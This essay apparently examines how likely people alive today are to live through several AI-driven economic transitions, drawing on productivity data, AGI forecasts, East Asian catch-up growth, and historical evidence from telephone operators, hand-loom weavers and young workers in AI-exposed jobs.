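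McKinsey's survey shows the same gap between individuals and organisations. In 2026, 80 per cent of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37 per cent said it had had any effect on their organisation's profits, about the same as a year earlier. Just 6 per cent attributed at least 5 per cent of profits to AI and called its effect significant. Their organisations differed from the rest partly in having redesigned their workflows around AI, as Hanson's argument would predict. But better-run firms may be more likely both to make money and to redesign their work, so the survey cannot show that redesign caused the profits.

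Profit is also an imperfect measure of progress. If every firm in an industry used AI to cut its costs by the same amount, competition might force them to pass the whole saving on to customers. Productivity should still rise, even though no firm would report higher profits.

American productivity grew by about 1.9 per cent in 2025, according to an estimate that Mint published before the official annual figures came out. That is close to the long-run average of about 2 per cent and much slower than during the internet boom. Many firms were spending heavily on data centres, which adds to output without showing that anyone's work has become more productive. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco found that productivity gains were close to zero once they removed the effect of this kind of investment.

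We can also estimate AI's effect from how much people use it. The share of American work hours involving generative AI rose from 4.1 per cent in late 2024 to 5.7 per cent in mid-2025, although about 41 per cent of workers used it at work by that November. In real workplaces, studies find average productivity gains of 15 to 30 per cent on the tasks where people use it. Therefore:

added productivity growth = 1.6 percentage points of work hours × 15 to 30 per cent = 0.24 to 0.48 percentage points

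Mint considers its version of this estimate almost certainly too generous, because it assumes that workers make productive use of all the time they save. They spend some of that time checking poor AI output, for example.

Even so, a contribution of this size would not be trivial, because steam at its peak added only about 0.4 points a year to British growth. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, or just under 0.5 points a year. That is also close to steam's peak, but only about a quarter of what computing added in the late 1990s.

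The figures so far fit the slow view better than the fast one, but we can't tell from them what comes next, since this could be the early dip of a J-curve. Paul Krugman warns against relying only on the story of electricity, in which large gains came after a long wait (Krugman (2026), *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*). The productivity boom from information technology faded disappointingly early, and the great boom after the Second World War did not come from radically new technologies.

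### Three technologies in one working life: South Korea and China

The post-war decades also provide the nearest precedent for several transitions in one lifetime. By Angus Maddison's estimates, in dollars of 1990 purchasing power, income per head in South Korea rose 23-fold between 1950 and 2008, from about $850 to $19,600. Over the same period it rose 15-fold in China, from about $450 to $6,700, and about threefold in the United States. South Korea's income per head in 1960 was close to that of the United States in 1820, but South Korea took less than 50 years to get from there to $19,600, while the United States took more than 160.

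The table gives approximate dates for three milestones, with the age of somebody born in 1950.

| Milestone | United States | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all rural homes have electricity | 1950s (under 10) | Late 1970s (under 30) | Late 1990s (late forties) |
| One motor vehicle for every five people | Late 1920s (not yet born) | Mid-1990s (mid-forties) | About 2020 (70) |
| Half the population uses the internet | About 2001 (51) | 2001 (51) | 2015 (65) |

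The first and last of these milestones were more than 70 years apart in the United States, but all three came within about 25 years in South Korea and China. An American born in 1950 grew up with electricity and cars, and was an adult when the internet arrived. A Korean born in a village the same year probably did homework by an oil lamp, since only about one rural home in eight had electricity in the mid-1960s. South Korea had one million motor vehicles when that person was 35 and ten million when they were 47. Internet use then rose from about 7 per cent of the population to more than half in three years.

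Work changed as much as homes did. Farming employed about 63 per cent of South Korean workers in 1963 and about 11 per cent in 2000. Many people who started out working in rice fields must have moved to factories and seen their children take office jobs.

This could be counted as three transitions or one, though the distinction may not have mattered much to a person living through it. Power lines, roads and data cables were separate investments, and each technology displaced different work. But the productivity gains overlapped, and economists usually describe the whole period as a single process of catching up with richer countries.

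China also shows that politics can delay the benefits of existing technologies for decades. Electric power, cars and tractors all existed in 1950, but most Chinese people had none of them. Growth became consistently fast only after the government began its market reforms in 1978. An AI that designed better machines would not have done much to shorten that delay.

An important limit of the comparison is that South Korea and China were adopting technologies that other countries had already proven. Hyundai launched the Pony, its first independent model, in 1975 with a Mitsubishi engine, a body by an Italian designer and a former British Leyland executive in charge of the project. Hyundai didn't have to work out whether cars were useful, how to lay out an assembly line or what a road network should look like. It could also sell to rich countries where people were already buying cars. Later adopters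 of electricity had the same advantage over the United States.

South Korea and China show how fast people and institutions can adapt under favourable conditions, but adaptation is usually slower. Most poor countries could buy the same machines and designs as South Korea, yet did not manage what it did. A leading economy also has nobody to copy in adapting to AI, because no country has yet worked out how an economy built around AI should run.

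Adopting a technology takes time because a country has to find out how best to use it, and then build the equipment and change how people work. South Korea could skip most of the finding out, but building the equipment and changing how people worked still took roughly 10 to 15 years for electricity and for cars. If AI could work out in advance how to use each new technology, the leading economies would be in something like South Korea's position, though they would still have to build the equipment and persuade people to change.

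## How likely are several transitions in the lifetime of people alive today?

Based on history alone, the chance that an 80-year life will include the arrival of at least two general-purpose technologies is 25 to 94 per cent, depending on which list of these technologies is used. Those figures don't account for AI. Forecasters have estimated when advanced AI will arrive, but none of the 2026 surveys discussed below reports a question about a second transition after it. Estimating the odds of several AI-driven transitions therefore means multiplying guesses, and plausible guesses give results from about 6 to about 50 per cent.

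### What past arrivals imply

The simplest estimate treats arrivals as random and independent of each other:

average arrivals per lifetime, m = arrivals on the list ÷ years covered × 80

chance of at least two = 1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m)

The chance of no arrivals is e^(−m) and the chance of exactly one is m × e^(−m), so the second formula subtracts both from 1.

Excluding nanotechnology, the broad list has 13 arrivals from about 1770 to 2000, so m is 13 ÷ 230 × 80, or about 4.5. The chance of no arrivals in a lifetime is then 1 per cent, of exactly one 5 per cent, and of at least two 94 per cent. The narrow list has three arrivals in about 250 years, so m is 0.96 and the chances are 38, 37 and 25 per cent respectively.

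Most people alive today have much less than 80 years left. The next table gives the chance of at least two further arrivals before a person turns 80, and adds a column for Perez's five technological revolutions.

| Age now | Broad list | Perez's revolutions | Narrow list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | 94 per cent | 52 per cent | 25 per cent |
| 20 | 85 per cent | 37 per cent | 16 per cent |
| 40 | 66 per cent | 22 per cent | 8 per cent |
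| 60 | 31 per cent | 7 per cent | 2 per cent |

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that technologies arrive independently. Several of the 13 arrivals depended on one another, and grouping related technologies, as Perez does, cuts the chance for a newborn from 94 to 52 per cent. But if one technology makes the next more likely, people who live just after a major arrival should expect to see more arrivals than average, and everyone alive today may be in that position.

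Hindsight inflates the rate too. Scholars drew up these lists knowing which technologies had succeeded, and the count begins around 1770 because steam engines were becoming useful then, so it was bound to include at least one arrival. Without steam, the narrow list has two arrivals in 250 years, and the chance of at least two in a lifetime falls from 25 to about 14 per cent. Three events are also too few to establish a rate. A standard 90 per cent confidence interval around the narrow list's rate puts the chance of at least two in a lifetime anywhere from 3 to 71 per cent.

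The calculation also counts arrivals rather than completed transitions, and none of the three past lives compared earlier contained more than one completed transition on the narrow list. Growth regimes have changed only twice in roughly 10,000 years, and at that rate the same formula gives about a 1-in-8,000 chance of two changes in one lifetime.

### When do forecasters expect advanced AI?

Forecasts can add what base rates leave out, but they date different things. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, along with "superforecasters", who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The results of its survey of April and May 2026 are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that meets two conditions:

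- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and experts put a quarter of the probability before 2039 and three-quarters before 2065. After including the 20 per cent chance that it doesn't happen this century, the experts' overall probabilities are roughly 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065.

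Strictly, this is a forecast of what a panel will agree on. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel, describes an error involving an earlier, similarly framed question and thanks the institute for revising its report.

Volunteers on the forecasting website Metaculus give an earlier date. In February 2026, they put the chance of AGI at 25 per cent by 2029 and 50 per cent by 2033, according to *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*. In July, Metaculus's own list of AGI questions showed October 2032 for the "first general AI system". To qualify, a system must pass a fixed set of tests, which include assembling a model car and holding a two-hour conversation with judges who try to expose it as a machine. A system could pass them all without outperforming good professionals in every office job, which may explain some of the gap between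 the two dates.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects advanced AI much sooner. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers or governments deliberately slow AI development. By this they mean, roughly, AI so good at research that a company would do better with automated researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

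These forecasts rest heavily on METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November. Such a surprise is a good reason to change a forecast, but the new evidence comes from one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, but she starts from the same report, so her calculation is not independent support.

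Other writers are more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a commentary on these forecasts, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 slightly below 50 per cent. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the fast forecasts depend too much on tidy benchmark tasks that a computer can mark. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google showing that AI reliably completes only much shorter pieces of real work. He finds that the gap between forecast and reality at OpenAI grew between June and October 2026.

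### How have earlier forecasts fared?

Most forecasters have recently underestimated how fast AI's abilities would improve, but have been about right on how little AI has changed the economy so far. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked his own forecasts and other people's. The first four rows below come from his review, and the fifth comes from the panel's spring survey.

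| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32 per cent by the end of 2026 | 94 per cent by September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solution of a famous unsolved mathematics problem | AI researchers, in December 2024: about 2054 | Claimed in September 2026, but nobody has formally verified it |
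| Effects on national output and employment | Most forecasters: nothing large yet | Nothing large yet |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long an expert needs | The panel's experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by early May 2026 |

The table includes mostly measures on which AI advanced quickly, so it may exaggerate how much forecasters underestimated progress. Todd found that leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, since what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months. The row on output and employment matters most for counting transitions, because a transition is a change in the economy, not in test scores.

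Forecast dates have also moved back and forth. In early 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses people at many kinds of mental work by 2027. A year later the project judged that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as expected and moved its date to between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). Nine months later it had returned to 2027. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* found that other forecasters also brought their dates forward in 2023 and 2024, pushed them back in 2025, and brought them forward again in the first months of 2026. Forecasts that can shift by several years within a few months are a poor basis for planning around a particular year, but someone with 60 years left would probably live to see advanced AI under any of them.

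### What do economists expect it to do to growth?

The largest recent survey of economists on this question ran from October 2025 to February 2026, before METR's report. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked 69 economists to forecast American growth, first under their own expectations about AI and then under three scenarios of AI progress by 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It can cut years of research to months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

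The economists gave that scenario a 14 per cent chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, gives their growth forecasts:

| | Growth of US output in 2050 |
|---|---|
| Median forecast, all things considered | 2.5 per cent a year |
| Median forecast if progress is rapid | 3.5 per cent a year |
| 80 per cent range if progress is rapid | 1.0 to 7.0 per cent a year |

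One extra percentage point is close to the additional growth that computing brought in the late 1990s. The economists expect this extra growth even though the share of adults in the labour force would fall from about 62 to 55 per cent, so output per worker would rise faster than the growth figures suggest. The forecast looks like one transition on the scale of electricity or computing. Several transitions at once would be more plausible if growth reached 7 per cent, at which the economy doubles about every ten years.

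The economists' reasons for caution included slow adoption, slow construction and an ageing population. Some doubted that a rich economy could keep growing at 10 per cent or more, because none ever has. Those who expected the highest growth mostly pointed to scientific breakthroughs.

Karger and colleagues found that the forecasters' long-run disagreement was mostly about what capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how fast AI would improve. Two economists could therefore agree on the date of AGI and still disagree about whether it would bring even one transition.

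Karger and colleagues also cite a much bolder estimate by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who see roughly even odds of "explosive growth" (growth far above recent rates) by 2100 if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labour. Such growth would probably be a change of growth regime, but it would still be only one event.

### From a date to a number of transitions

Zvi points out that people who discuss AI "timelines" may mean different dates, such as when a system with certain abilities first exists or when it affects the physical world. A transition ends much later than either. If AGI arrives in 2050, the panel's median, and the economy takes 30 years to adjust, the transition would end in 2080. Someone born in 1990 would then be 90, and someone born in 2020 would be 60, with perhaps 20 years left to see another.

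A transition could also come without AGI. The panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts gave, on average, a 35 per cent chance of level 8, 24 per cent of level 9 and 11 per cent of level 10. They therefore see a 70 per cent chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity by 2040, although their dates for AGI imply only about a 20 per cent chance of it by 2039. Many of them must think that AI well short of AGI would be enough to have that much impact.

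For a person to live through several AI-driven transitions, three things have to happen:

1. AI brings one transition.
2. That transition finishes, or another begins to overlap with it, early enough to leave time for a second.
3. A second transition does follow, and it passes the test for separateness, with new investment, different work displaced and its own rise in productivity.

The chance of all three is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second if the first happens, times the chance of the third if both happen. The next table does this for someone aged 20 who lives to 80. **The percentages are illustrations and nobody's forecast.**

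| Step | Cautious illustration | Fast illustration |
|---|---|---|
| AI brings one transition | 60 per cent | 90 per cent |
| It leaves time for a second | 40 per cent | 80 per cent |
| A separate second transition follows | 25 per cent | 70 per cent |
| All three | 6 per cent | 50 per cent |

The cautious column is for readers who think AI will take 40 or 50 years to change the economy, and that chatbots, agents and robots are stages of one transition. The fast column is for readers who expect the first transition to take about 20 years, and expect robots or automated research to then force firms to rebuild again.

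An earlier date for AGI mainly affects the first two steps. If the cautious reader accepted the fast numbers for both but kept 25 per cent for the third, their overall estimate would rise from 6 to 18 per cent. Even certainty that the first two steps would happen would raise it only to 25 per cent. The result therefore depends heavily on the third step, and AGI forecasts are of little help in estimating it.

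Speed also makes the third step harder to pass, because transitions that come close together are hard to tell apart. Someone who expects AI to take over office work and factory work within a few years of each other might lower the third number in the fast column from 70 to 30 per cent, which would cut the total from 50 to 22 per cent.

Multiplying steps like this can also produce too low an estimate. People who split a prediction into many parts tend to set the probability of each part too low. The second and third steps should also be judged on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. If AI has just reorganised the economy within 20 years, a second transition looks more likely than it does today. The three steps also leave out transitions that new energy sources or biotechnology might bring without much help from AI.

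Other possibilities lower the odds of several transitions. The AI Futures forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, although the forecasters are calling for one. One of them, Eli Lifland, fears that people could lose control of the future within 3 to 12 months. Some of the economists also mentioned war or social collapse. A person could therefore see very advanced AI early and still not live through two transitions.

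### The question forecasters have not answered

The closest thing to a forecast of a second transition comes from an earlier round of the panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes questions about whether AI's contribution to its own development could lead to an explosion of capabilities. These questions bear on how quickly the first transition might produce another, but they concern what AI can do, not how many times the economy reorganises.

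A suitable question would have to be conditional, such as "If American productivity grows by at least 3 per cent a year for ten years before 2045, how likely is a second surge, based on different equipment and affecting different jobs, before 2080?" Prediction markets, where people bet on events, have rarely offered such questions, partly because organisers must refund every bet if the condition is not met, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains. AI forecasters will answer any number of them, and they now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. But about a year earlier, they did significantly worse when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them on conditional questions. Nobody could check an answer about 2080 for decades, so people could judge its reliability only by the forecaster's record on shorter-term questions.

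## What would several transitions do to a working life?

In past transitions, young people often started out in the new occupations, while many older workers finished their careers in the old ones. This can work when a career spans one transition. If it spans several, someone who trains for the newest kind of work at 20 may be an older worker in a shrinking occupation by 40.

Relying on new workers to adapt also takes too long if transitions come close together. Suppose everyone works for 45 years and the same number of people start work each year. In 20 years, new workers would replace 44 per cent of the workforce. If a transition began every 20 years, an economy that adapted only through new workers would be less than halfway through one when the next began.

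### Why some transitions depend on the young

Some transitions can happen without waiting for a new generation of workers. In *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024) compared the American response to new manufacturing technology after 1900, including electricity and the assembly line, with the response to computing and communications after 1980. They measured how heavily each occupation depended on the industries that used the new technology, then used census records of men aged 16 to 64 to see whether employment grew faster in the more exposed occupations.

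| | Manufacturing, 1900–1940 | Computing and communications, 1980–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Employment in exposed occupations | Grew faster from the start | Grew faster only after 2000 |
| Pay in exposed occupations, relative to others | Changed little | Rose quickly in the 1980s |
| Extra response of men under 30, compared with older men | 21 per cent larger | 124 per cent larger |

Over 40 years, the shift of workers towards computing was only about half as large as the earlier shift towards manufacturing. Almost all of it came from younger men.

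Adão and colleagues explain the difference by how far old skills carried over to the new work. A craftsman in 1900 could adapt his manual skills to factory machinery, but few people in 1980 had skills close to those of a programmer. In their model, the adjustment runs as follows:

1. A new technology raises pay in the occupations that use it.
2. If older workers' skills carry over, many of them move, and the pay gap soon narrows.
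3. If their skills don't carry over, few of them move, and the gap stays wide.
4. Young people choosing what to learn can then expect many years of higher pay, so they train for the new occupations and gradually replace the people who retire.

If skills do not carry over at all, the model implies that people already working in 1980 could expect to miss about half of the adjustment. *Technological Transitions with Skill Heterogeneity Across Generations*, an earlier paper by the same economists, found a similar pattern in training, with a strong response to recent technology among the young and a weak one among the old.

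Pay in computing occupations rose about two decades before employment did, which is a good argument that employers wanted such workers early and could not find them. If computers had simply spread more slowly than electric motors, pay should also have risen slowly. It is less clear that skills explain the whole difference. Adão and colleagues had no detailed record of what each job involved in 1900, so they applied modern descriptions to both periods, and they admit they cannot say how much of the difference these descriptions account for.

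Either pattern could recur with AI. In a later article, Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2025) suggest that people may be able to use language models with the skills they already have, which would make the adjustment fast. More advanced systems might require skills that few people have, and the adjustment would then fall mainly on new workers, as it did with computing.

### Telephone operators

In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women, and most operators were young. They connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Over the next 20 years AT&T, the dominant telephone company, installed mechanical switches in more than half of the country's network, and callers began to dial for themselves.

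*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) covers about 2,850 smaller cities, of which 261 had switched to dialling by 1940. The telephone company usually switched all of a city's customers at once, and the date could depend on little more than a local manager's decision. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939.

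Feigenbaum and Gross followed individual operators from one census to the next, using family trees to trace women who had changed their names when they married. They compared operators in cities that switched with those in cities that did not, and compared both groups with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods.

Ten years later, operators in cities that had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators, a fall of about a third. Women who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have any job, while the effect on younger women was smaller and less certain. Those who still worked were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. A 1933 government survey covered 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had found work elsewhere, but many had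 been unemployed in between and earned less than before.

Young women who reached working age after the switch did much better. The number of young operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent, yet the share of young women in work did not change. Among those who worked, the share employed as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurant jobs rose by 0.8 points and the share working as typists or secretaries rose by 0.5 points. Secretaries earned about as much as operators, but restaurant workers earned less. Feigenbaum and Gross found no general fall in young women's wages, although their data could not rule out a change of 10 per cent in either direction.

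Employers probably found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not employed secretaries before. In cities that relied on manufacturing, and during the Great Depression, new jobs were less likely to make up for the lost ones.

The switch eliminated about 2 per cent of young women's jobs in one occupation, while offices and restaurants were expanding. If AI automated both office and restaurant work within a few years, the next cohort would have fewer other jobs to take.

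The history of the telephone also shows how a slow national transition can be sudden for the people in it, such as an operator in Lawrence who lost her job on a particular day. Inventors had developed mechanical switching in the 1880s, but AT&T began to install it only in the late 1910s, and the whole process took nearly a century, according to *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021).

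### Hand-loom weavers

British hand-loom weavers went through two changes in their trade, and the first one helped them. The spinning jenny, invented in the 1760s, made yarn and cloth cheaper, and people bought more cloth. Weaving was still done by hand, so demand for weavers grew and their wages rose, as Kishtainy explains.

Then the power loom mechanised weaving itself. In the 1840s, Friedrich Engels described hand-loom weavers in Manchester who worked 18 hours a day and barely survived, because their wages had collapsed and they had few other jobs to go to.

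The second change happened within one career. In his 1835 history of the cotton industry, Edward Baines put the number of power looms in Britain at about 2,400 in 1813 and 100,000 in 1833. Someone who began weaving at 15 in 1795, while the trade was still prosperous, would have been 33 in 1813 and 53 in 1833.

The first change may have made the second one worse, because good wages gave people a reason to become weavers. A weaver in 1795 who judged machines by experience would have expected the next one to help too. A programmer who earns more today because of AI could be wrong to expect the same of the next tool. A tool that does part of a job can raise demand for the rest of it, until another tool does the rest.

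The weavers also had worse luck than the young women who would have become telephone operators. Kishtainy cites the economic historian Robert Allen, who found that British wages in general stagnated during the early decades of the Industrial Revolution, even as output per worker rose. Wages began to keep pace with output only after the middle of the nineteenth century, when the weaver who started in 1795 would have been over 70.

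### What is a skill worth if it may not last?

Frequent transitions would also change what it makes sense to learn. Suppose a skill adds 5,000 a year to a person's earnings until it becomes obsolete. Its value today is:

value = 5,000 ÷ (r + h)

Here r is the interest rate, which makes later earnings worth less than earlier ones, and h is the chance each year that the skill becomes obsolete. If r is 5 per cent and h is 2 per cent, the skill lasts 50 years on average and is worth 5,000 ÷ 0.07, or about 71,000. If h rises to 10 per cent, the skill lasts 10 years on average and is worth 5,000 ÷ 0.15, or about 33,000.

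The formula treats a skill as usable forever. To account for retirement, we can multiply the value by 1 − e^(−(r + h) × T), where T is the number of years until retirement.

| Yearly chance of obsolescence | Value, ignoring retirement | Value with 45 years left | Value with 15 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 71,000 | 68,000 | 46,000 |
| 10 per cent | 33,000 | 33,000 | 30,000 |

A young person gains about 22,000 more than an older one from learning the same skill if the skill lasts, but less than 4,000 more if it doesn't. This is a problem for any economy that relies on the young to adapt, because in the model of Adão and colleagues, young people train for new occupations because they expect many years of higher pay. If transitions came often, employers might have to offer much more than an extra 5,000 a year to persuade anybody to train.

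Long courses lose the most value. A course that costs 50,000 in fees and lost earnings is a good investment for a school-leaver if the skill is worth 68,000, but not if it is worth 33,000. The skill may also become obsolete before the student finishes. Over a six-year course, the chance of this is about 11 per cent when h is 2 per cent and 47 per cent when h is 10 per cent. Several short courses spread over a career would be safer than one long course at the start.

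General skills become more attractive than specialised ones for the same reason. Suppose a specialised skill adds 5,000 a year and a general one adds 3,000. If both have a 2 per cent chance of becoming obsolete each year, the specialised skill is worth 71,000 and the general one 43,000. If the specialised skill's chance rises to 10 per cent and the general skill's stays at 2 per cent, the general skill is worth 10,000 more.

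But general skills are not necessarily safe from AI. AI systems already write, summarise and calculate, which are among the most general skills. AI may also be better at replacing knowledge that people can write down and teach than knowledge they pick up through years of practice. If so, much of what students learn on a general course could be at risk, and the safest skills would be those they can learn only on the job.

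### Young workers in exposed jobs

Some recent evidence suggests that those first jobs are becoming harder to get. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. They divided occupations into fifths by how much of the work AI could affect.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three fifths. The exposed occupations ended up with about 89 young workers for every 110 they would have had if they had kept pace with the rest. This shortfall of 19 per cent was up from 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

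The shortfall came from weaker hiring. Young people who already had exposed jobs were no more likely to leave them than before. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it as an aid, although more recent data on AI use make this second finding less clear.

This is nearly the reverse of what happened to the telephone operators, among whom experienced workers suffered most. It does resemble what happened to the women who came after them, since young people have found some work in less exposed occupations. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the ADP sample fell by only 2 per cent, but it grew in every older age group, so other jobs do not seem to have made up the whole loss.

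Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI caused any of this. Fortune (2026) reports that critics, including economists at Google, disputed the original version of the study as soon as it appeared in 2025. Other possible explanations include remote work, higher interest rates that hurt some industries more than others, and problems in the graduate job market that have little to do with AI.

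The next table shows how allowing for these explanations affects the difference in employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations.

| What the comparison allows for | Difference in growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 |
| Interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of college graduates in the occupation | −9.1 |
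| All three | −8.0 |

Interest rates and remote work explain little of the difference, but adjusting for education halves it. After adjusting for all three, the margin of error is wide enough that the true difference could be zero. But AI may be hurting graduates by doing the sort of work they learned in college, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

The timing is also disputed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge, as several other studies found, that exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. They argue that the decline since November 2022 is new because the exposed occupations had by then returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position. The gap is also larger in the ADP records than in national surveys, and the ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations.

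Employers in general have also been hiring less and laying off fewer people. This hurts anyone looking for a first job, and it may hurt graduates more because they start work later. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree.

According to SIEPR, the Stanford policy institute, other researchers have found that hiring of young workers in exposed jobs began to weaken in the United States and Britain in 2022. But ChatGPT came out at the end of November that year, so any decline that began earlier must have had another cause.

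There is little sign of an effect on workers as a whole. Employment in the ADP sample grew by about 6 per cent, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite three other studies that found no widespread losses in exposed jobs, and most executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect on employment at their firms.

The fall in hiring looks real, but AI could have caused anywhere from very little to most of it. If the fall continues, some of today's 22-year-olds will reach the next transition without the experience that has so far protected older workers from this one.

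### Could the gains outweigh the losses?

A transition that makes an economy richer could, in principle, leave nobody worse off. Suppose it raises output by 10 per cent, while 5 per cent of workers lose 40 per cent of their pay. If pay makes up 60 per cent of output, their losses come to 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 1.2 per cent of output. About an eighth of the gain would be enough to compensate them in full.

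The difficulty is partly political and partly one of timing. Workers may lose their pay years before the rest of the economy sees much benefit, as the weavers did. Adão and colleagues calculate that when skills do not carry over, consumption takes longer to rise and most of the benefit goes to later generations. Several transitions in a row could make this worse if a person suffered the early losses from each one and retired before the gains arrived.

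AI might also make it easier to change occupation. Kishtainy describes a proposal by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo to develop AI that tailors lessons to each student, which they think would require more teachers. When Adão and colleagues let some older workers retrain in their model, the economy adjusted faster and less of the burden fell on the young.

So far this is more of a hope than a finding. The benefit would also be limited, because if AI made a skill quick to learn, more people would learn it and the extra pay would shrink. But cheaper training would help older workers in particular. In the example above, a skill with a 10 per cent yearly chance of becoming obsolete is worth 30,000 to a 50-year-old who plans to retire at 65. A course that cost 40,000 would not be worth taking, but it would be if AI cut the cost to 20,000 and the skill still paid an extra 5,000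 a year.

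## How would governments prepare for a series of transitions?

A government that expects one large transition can treat it as an emergency by passing a law and paying for temporary help, then go back to normal. If several transitions are coming, it may not have time to learn from one before the next begins. Whoever gains most from an early transition may shape the later ones, and temporary help may have to become permanent.

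Experts disagree about how to prepare. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to start work now on specific challenges. Hanson, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures that would help whatever happens. Some leaders of AI companies want to slow AI down, which could leave more time between transitions.

### Learning in time

Lessons from one transition help with the next only if the government has time to use them:

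gap between transitions > years until the harm is clear + years to pass a law + years until the law takes effect

Laws have often taken longer than this. Cotton mills like the one Arkwright opened in 1771 soon employed large numbers of children. Parliament limited the hours of apprentices in textile mills in 1802 and of other children in cotton mills in 1819, but mill owners widely ignored both acts because hardly anyone enforced them. Someone born in 1770 would have been 63 when the Factory Act of 1833 created paid inspectors, four for the whole country.

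In the United States, injured workers once had to sue their employers and prove them at fault, and many got little or nothing. New York passed a compulsory compensation law in 1910, but the state's highest court struck it down on 24 March 1911. The next day, a fire at the Triangle garment factory in New York City killed 146 people. Later that year, Wisconsin passed the first state compensation law that lasted. Most states had one by 1920, but Mississippi did not pass one until 1948.

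By Perez's dates, the next technological revolution had already begun in both cases. Britain got its factory inspectors four years after the trial of the *Rocket*, and Wisconsin passed its law three years after the first Model T. The American laws were still useful in the age of mass production because they covered injuries from any machine.

The European Union has moved faster with AI. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. Its main rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. That year the EU postponed them to December 2027, six years and eight months after the proposal, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready.

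AI changed a great deal in the meantime. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that in four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. AI has improved faster at programming than at most things, so this example probably overstates the change in other fields. But the Act's drafters did not foresee even the products that most people now think of as AI. ChatGPT came out 19 months after the proposal, which had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators had to add them during the negotiations.

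Suppose a technology's harms take ten years to become clear, and a law then takes another seven years to come into force, about as long as the AI Act. If new technologies arrive every 40 years, the law is in force 23 years before the next one. If they arrive every ten years, the law comes into force seven years after the next one. If they arrive every five years, three newer technologies are already in use by then, and the law will help with them only if it is general enough, as the American compensation laws were.

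### Who comes out ahead

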